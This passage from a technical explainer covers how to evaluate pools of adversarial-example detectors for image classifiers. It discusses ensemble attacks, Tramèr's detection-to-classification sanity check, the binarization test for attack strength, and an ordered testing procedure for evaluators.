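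To find a good mixture of noise vectors, the attacker starts with equal weights on the classifiers and searches for the noise that works best against the weighted group. The attacker then shifts weight towards the classifiers that this noise didn't fool, and repeats the search. The final attack picks at random from the noise vectors found. For linear classifiers, this provably approaches the best possible attack, provided that each search finds the best noise for the current weights.

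For a fixed number of linear classifiers, that search takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the images get larger. If the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case efficiently. For neural networks there is no guarantee either way, and Perdomo and Singer approximated the search with PGD.

The tests ran the attacks on five ImageNet networks with different architectures, using 100 images that all five classified correctly and an L2 budget of 0.8. The last column shows how often the attack failed, using for each image the network that it fooled least.

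| Attack | Average accuracy of the five networks | Accuracy of the least-fooled network |
|---|---|---|
| Best noise made for a single network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Noise made for the networks' averaged outputs | 26.2% | 55% |
| One noise aimed at all five | 16.2% | 36% |
| Random mixture of noises | 15.1% | 24.2% |

The first row is the best evidence here for redundancy. When noise was made for one network, at least one other network was still correct on 99% of the images. Diversity can therefore protect a pool of networks from an attacker who knows only one of them. The last two rows show how much of this protection is lost when the attacker knows them all.

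An evaluator who attacks the average of a pool, or its members one by one, may therefore miss failures that a joint attack would find. Perdomo and Singer also assume that the attacker knows every classifier, partly because practitioners often download ready-made models that attackers can download too. The same reasoning applies to a pool of off-the-shelf detectors.

The NP-hardness result gives little assurance that a pool of detectors is secure. It concerns the hardest cases as the number of models grows, and an attacker needs only noise that is good enough. For linear models, the exact search covers every combination of verdicts, and four yes-or-no detectors have just 16. Perdomo and Singer also proved that if some noise within the budget fools all the linear classifiers at once, PGD can find a nearly optimal solution efficiently, and they report that such noise often exists.

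The game differs from the detection problem in two ways. The minimax aggregator always gives the same answer for the same image instead of picking a detector at random, so an attacker who knows the aggregator faces a fixed target and doesn't need to randomize the attack. The attacker must also fool the classifier while keeping the combined score low, whereas in the game the attacker only has to cause wrong labels. The theorems would have to be proved again for this setting, and the proof for linear models wouldn't cover the small neural networks in the 2024 pool.

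### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε could build a classifier about equally robust at distance ε/2. Evaluators can use this proof to spot implausible results without running any attacks.

Here, "robust" means that the system accepts a clean image and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Given an image that an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, the new classifier works as follows:

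1. Search all the images within ε/2 of the one received.
2. Find one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the original classifier's label for that image.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the clean image is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of the clean one. At that distance, the detector accepts only images that the original classifier labels correctly, so the label is always correct.

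This classifier is impossible to run in practice because it would have to search too many images. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR10, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels within ε/2, so the number of images has more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr therefore presents the result as a sanity check. He applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

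The proof leaves open the possibility that detection is easier to compute than robust classification. A developer might add that a very robust classifier surely exists, since people can still recognise the altered pictures. But the proof also shows that the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, so the developer would have to believe that an ordinary training set, which has so far produced only moderately robust classifiers, contained enough information for a far better one.

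The check also works on the aggregator, though this calculation is not from Tramèr or from Granese and colleagues. At the L∞ budget of 0.25, the aggregator catches 95% of the images attacked with the usual 12 arms and flags 8.8% of clean ones. The classifier gets 6.7% of clean images wrong. If these figures held against every possible attack, at most 5 + 8.8 + 6.7 = 20.5% of images would cause an error, so there would be a classifier with at least 79.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.125. The large L∞-robust network that Croce and Hein used as a starting point had 65.6% accuracy at about a quarter of that budget. The aggregator's 95% detection rate therefore almost certainly applies to the 12 arms and not to all L∞ noise, as the adaptive tests confirmed.

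With several norms, the evaluator has to apply the check to each one separately. The proof adds two distances of ε/2 to get ε, which works only if both use the same norm.

### Testing the attack

An adaptive attack that fails can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to tell the difference in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Their binarization test gives the attack a problem that is known to have a solution:

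1. Take a clean image and generate random altered versions of it, some well inside the budget and at least one near its edge.
2. Keep the defended network's feature layers, but replace its last layer with a new one that has two classes.
3. Train the new layer to put the clean image and the inner versions in one class and the edge versions in the other. Each edge version is now an adversarial example for the modified network.
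4. Run the original attack on the modified network and see whether it finds any adversarial example.
5. Repeat for many images.

If the attack succeeds on only 60 of 100 images, it has missed solutions that certainly exist for the other 40, so its failures against the real defence are weak evidence that the defence works. The evaluator should also try random noise on the modified networks. If noise succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the problem was too easy to be a useful test of the attack.

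Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks that broke those defences did pass the test. Passing does not prove that an attack is strong enough, because adversarial examples may be harder to find for the real network than for the modified one.

A pool of detectors complicates the test. At least one edge version must also get past the combined detector, or the attack may have no solution to find. The 2024 detectors read the classifier's ten raw scores, so the evaluator would have to keep the original last layer and add the two-class layer beside it.

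### The order of the tests

Running the least demanding tests first makes sense, because a detector that fails one doesn't need the more demanding ones. Carlini and Wagner found that many detectors miss attacks even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector. No guidance from 2025 or 2026 seems to specifically address multi-armed tests of detectors, but the 2025 AttackBench results are a good reason to start with the attack code.

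1. **Run every attack on the undefended classifier.** This catches faults in the code or the settings.
2. **Run the multi-armed test.** Score each arm alone and then all of them together. If one ordinary arm gets through on most images, fix the detector before going further.
3. **Apply Tramèr's check to the results.** If they imply a classifier far better than any known one, assume that stronger attacks exist and plan to spend most of the remaining time looking for them.
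4. **Attack the detectors as well as the classifier.** Attack each detector alone, then all of them, then the combined score that the defender actually uses. Vary the balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detectors until the worst result no longer lies at the edge of the range.
5. **Run the binarization test on the strongest adaptive attack.** If the attack fails, improve it and return to step 4.
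6. **Repeat steps 4 and 5 whenever the pool changes.** A new detector changes the combined score, and an attack designed for the old pool may understate the damage that a new one could do.
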